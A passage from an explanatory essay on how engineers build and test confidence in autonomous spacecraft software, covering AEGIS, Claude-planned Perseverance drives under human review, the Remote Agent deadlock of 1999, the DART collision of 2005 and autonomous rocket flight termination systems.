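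The trust score also misses unearned trust, like that of the cargo dispatchers who had seen only a polished video, because the levels record acceptance after a demonstration. The levels are more useful for planning demonstrations than for detecting unearned trust.

Jones and colleagues found that the lack of a common vocabulary hindered the partnership's work. In their glossary, a system is trusted once it has met an assessor's threshold of confidence, and trustworthy if it *should* meet that threshold. Under this definition, an assessor could make a spacecraft trustworthy by lowering the threshold. MITRE's definition, which Hobbs and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

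Hobbs and colleagues offered the levels as a starting point and asked for reports of how they worked in practice, including bad results. The levels could help a programme manager notice when a system is nearly ready to fly but its operators have never seen it, though they do not replace an authority's examination of the evidence.

### How operators build confidence in flight

Operators can begin by letting the software choose an action without carrying it out. NASA did this with AEGIS, which picks out interesting rocks in a rover's pictures and points an instrument at them. Engineers first sent it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years and the team could accept more risk. They let it perform more of the planning steps over time, and allowed it to make an observation only after they had gained confidence in its choices. The Curiosity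 rover has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016, and Perseverance had it from the start of its main mission.

This is good evidence for choosing rocks, where a mistake wastes a little time, but it would be weaker evidence for docking. A controller that only makes suggestions is tested only in positions that another controller has steered into. Once it steers for itself, its own small errors can take it to positions that never came up in the trial. Even software that controls nothing can interfere with other programs or corrupt data, though Hobbs and colleagues think good software engineering can generally prevent this.

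Waiting until an extended mission to try autonomous functions, as NASA did with Opportunity, means a failure does less harm, but the spacecraft may not last long enough. ASTERIA, a small space telescope, tested several autonomous functions after its main mission. It was lost before the programme ended, so the team ran the remaining demonstrations on a ground testbed.

Another approach is to let the software act within limits. While Curiosity drives, a program checks the rover's state eight times a second and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. At 4 centimetres per second, close to its top speed, the rover moves half a centimetre between checks. If the decision to stop had to come from Earth, the rover would drive 48 metres during a 20-minute exchange of signals. This onboard monitoring is a form of run-time assurance, and it suits a rover because a stationary rover is usually safe.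 A descending lander has no equivalent of stopping, and a spacecraft that shuts off its thrusters near another one keeps drifting.

For docking, engineers can replace the dangerous part of the encounter with a simulation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a sequence borrowed from tests of uncrewed aircraft:

1. Both spacecraft exist only in a computer.
2. A physical stand-in on the ground, such as a platform floating on air, takes the place of one of them.
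3. A real spacecraft in orbit manoeuvres around a partner that is simulated on the ground.
4. Two real spacecraft fly 50 kilometres apart, but their software receives positions that put them 1 kilometre apart.
5. The two spacecraft finally approach each other.

The fourth step tests real thrusters, computers and delays without risking a collision. It can't fully test the sensors, because a camera 50 kilometres from a satellite doesn't capture the same images as it would from 1 kilometre. Someone has to supply the missing images or measurements, and any mistake in them carries over into the test.

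Another cautious way to introduce autonomy is as a backup. NASA developed a camera-based navigation system that could bring the crew of its Orion capsule home if contact with Earth failed. It planned to validate and certify the system on the outward leg of the uncrewed Artemis I flight. Ground stations normally supply the navigation data, so engineers could compare the system's results with theirs.

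More recently, a language model has planned drives on Mars. In December 2025 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that operates the rovers, had Anthropic's Claude study images from orbit and choose waypoints for Perseverance. Engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes, partly because ground-level images showed sand ripples more clearly. Before sending the commands to Mars, they tested them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later.

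JPL could check each plan before the rover moved, so it did not have to show that the language model was trustworthy. This works while a drive takes hours to prepare and experts have time to study the plan. If a model produced plans for dozens of rovers a day, reviewers might start approving them without looking closely, and the drives' safety would then depend more on the model.

### Remote Agent, 1999

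NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test risky technologies, including Remote Agent, the first artificial intelligence to control a NASA spacecraft without human supervision. Controllers usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent received goals, such as running the ion engine for no more than twelve hours, and worked out the commands itself. One part made plans, a second carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

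*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team tested the Remote Agent software. They ran 269 tests of the planner and more than 300 tests on a fast, simple simulator, and repeated both sets for six versions of the software. On one of the most realistic testbeds, they could fit only ten tests into four weeks. The planner might have to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day experiment, which was too many to test, so the team identified 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The results implied that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, or some 14 minutes in all, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

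Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. It made a plan, dealt with a simulated camera fault and started the engine. By seven the next morning, controllers could see that it had not switched the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy, but the part of Remote Agent that carried out plans had stopped.

Two processes were each waiting for a signal from the other. The faulty code worked like this:

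1. A process checked whether a new signal had arrived.
2. If none had, it paused until the next one.
3. When a signal came, it resumed and sent a signal to the other process.

In flight, a signal arrived in the brief gap between one process's check and its pause. The process missed the signal and paused. The other process would send nothing more until it got a reply, so both waited indefinitely. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the pause a single step that nothing can interrupt.

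Two years earlier, in 1997, researchers had found the same kind of error in another section of the code. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used model checking, in which a computer examines every order in which the processes in a model of the program could run. They found five errors, including one of this kind. Programmers did not write the code that later failed until that study had ended, and nobody model-checked it before the flight. The study was meant to evaluate the method, and building the model by hand had taken about 12 person-weeks.

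After the failure, the researchers looked for the bug without help from the Remote Agent team. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and the rest modelled those lines and demonstrated the deadlock within a weekend. They already knew roughly which processes had failed, and several recognised the pattern from 1997, so the same search might have taken much longer before the flight. Still, their result shows that the method could expose an error that testing had missed.

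The error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system tests or in thousands of runs on the ground, but it appeared within a day in space. Three thousand clean runs would put the error's rate below about 1 in 1,000, provided the timing in flight matched the timing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which processes run is very sensitive to the operating environment. The ground tests may have sampled the wrong timings.

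The mission's managers agreed to a second, six-hour run, which the Remote Agent team designed and tested overnight. The managers refused to install a fix for the deadlock because the team had not tested it enough, and they judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. In the second run, a message about the engine was lost for reasons the team never discovered. The loss was harmless, and Remote Agent achieved the rest of its objectives. According to JPL, it responded correctly to all four simulated faults.

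The experiment therefore demonstrated its listed capabilities, but not that Remote Agent could be left in charge of a distant spacecraft, where a deadlock might leave an engine running for much longer. The arrangement was reasonably safe for a short experiment because a single command from the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut Remote Agent down.

The managers' trust in Remote Agent is harder to judge. They had also agreed to skip a 12-hour trial meant to build confidence, and Bernard and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the managers were already confident. But an earlier problem with the spacecraft and preparations for an asteroid encounter had left only one week for the experiment. The managers may have skipped the trial because they trusted Remote Agent, because they were short of time or because they could switch it off.

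At the start of the flight, the planner searched through many more possibilities than its duplicate on the ground had, which made even its designers uneasy. The cause was harmless, since the spacecraft held a different file of asteroids to photograph, and the planner still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics.

### DART, 2005

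NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to approach an old communications satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. It got near the satellite as planned, but collided with it less than 11 hours into the 24-hour mission.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to several mistakes that would have been harmless on their own. DART's software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimates with measurements from a satellite navigation receiver. If they differed too much, it discarded the estimates and started again from the measurements. But the receiver's speed measurement was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, an error that, uncorrected, would shift the calculated position by 108 metres in three minutes. The estimates soon diverged from the measurements again,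 and the software restarted about every three minutes for the whole mission. The thrusters kept firing to correct errors that were partly imaginary, which used up fuel.

The specification required the software to cope with speed errors of up to 2 metres per second, but the design could not. Ground tests missed the problem because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly. Most of the team did not know that the software used this measurement. Shortly before launch, engineers also changed how much weight the software gave to its measurements, and schedule pressure left no time to test the change properly. The original setting would have ended the cycle of restarts.

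DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius before it could begin measuring its distance from the satellite with a close-range sensor. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on it could aim accurately at the satellite but couldn't measure how far away it was.

DART's collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it relied on the same navigation data. At the moment of collision, DART was moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and backing off.

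Controllers had seen that DART was using too much fuel but could not intervene, because its designers had given it no means of receiving commands. The designers considered this in keeping with a demonstration of autonomy, but a system that can be stopped is still autonomous in any useful sense. Remote Agent could be switched off, and only part of an experiment was lost when it failed.

DART showed a real capability for reaching a satellite's vicinity, but it met none of its 14 requirements for operating close by. Its flight software could not be depended on to avoid the one thing a rendezvous spacecraft must not do. (The satellite survived and returned to service after resetting itself.)

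The people responsible were also overconfident. NASA had chosen DART as a cheap, high-risk experiment, proposed at $47 million. By launch it had cost $110 million and become a prominent part of the agency's exploration plans. NASA was therefore much less willing to see it fail, but did not require correspondingly stronger evidence before launch. According to the investigators, inexperience also led the design team to reject expert advice because it seemed risky to carry out.

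The investigators recommended that future rendezvous spacecraft use sensors completely independent of their main navigation to avoid collisions. They also wanted NASA to check simulators as rigorously as flight software, and to analyse what happens when a part works badly as well as when it stops working. DART's analysts had considered the complete loss of a navigation component but not a receiver that gave slightly wrong measurements.

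The late change to DART's software exposes another gap in the STAR levels, which have no rule for how an update affects a system's score. Under one of the machine-learning scales that Hobbs and colleagues reviewed, any change prompted by monitoring or user feedback returns the system to level 7, and it has to reach the higher levels again.

### Software that can destroy a rocket

Authorities have nevertheless approved autonomous software that can destroy a rocket or shut off its engines if the rocket veers towards a populated area. For decades, a safety officer on the ground made that decision by watching tracking data, and could send a destruct command by radio. An autonomous flight termination system carries its own navigation sensors and computers. Before launch, engineers load it with rules, such as boundaries that the rocket must not cross, and the system ends the flight if the rocket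 breaks one.

SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. On earlier flights it had run in the background, unable to destroy the rocket, while a human officer kept control. Those flights showed whether it would have destroyed a healthy rocket by mistake, but provided little evidence about how it would handle a stray one, because most of the rockets stayed on course.

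Where a stray rocket could do serious harm, US launch rules require a flight safety system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating that directly would take about 3,000 consecutive activations without a failure. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so engineers instead test the components, analyse how they could fail together, and run the software through simulated flights that go wrong. They also have to check the rules for each mission.

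Deciding when to destroy a rocket is much easier to certify than finding a runway in a photograph. Engineers can write down the conditions as limits on the rocket's position and speed, and calculate the right answer for any simulated flight. The software doesn't learn, and independent sensors can supply its data. The authority can also approve the software without asking whether people living near the launch site support its use, although they depend on it at every launch.

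Software that makes the right decision is only part of the system. In April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship rocket lost control over the Gulf of Mexico. The termination system detected the problem and fired its explosives, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later. SpaceX had to strengthen the system and requalify it before the next flight.
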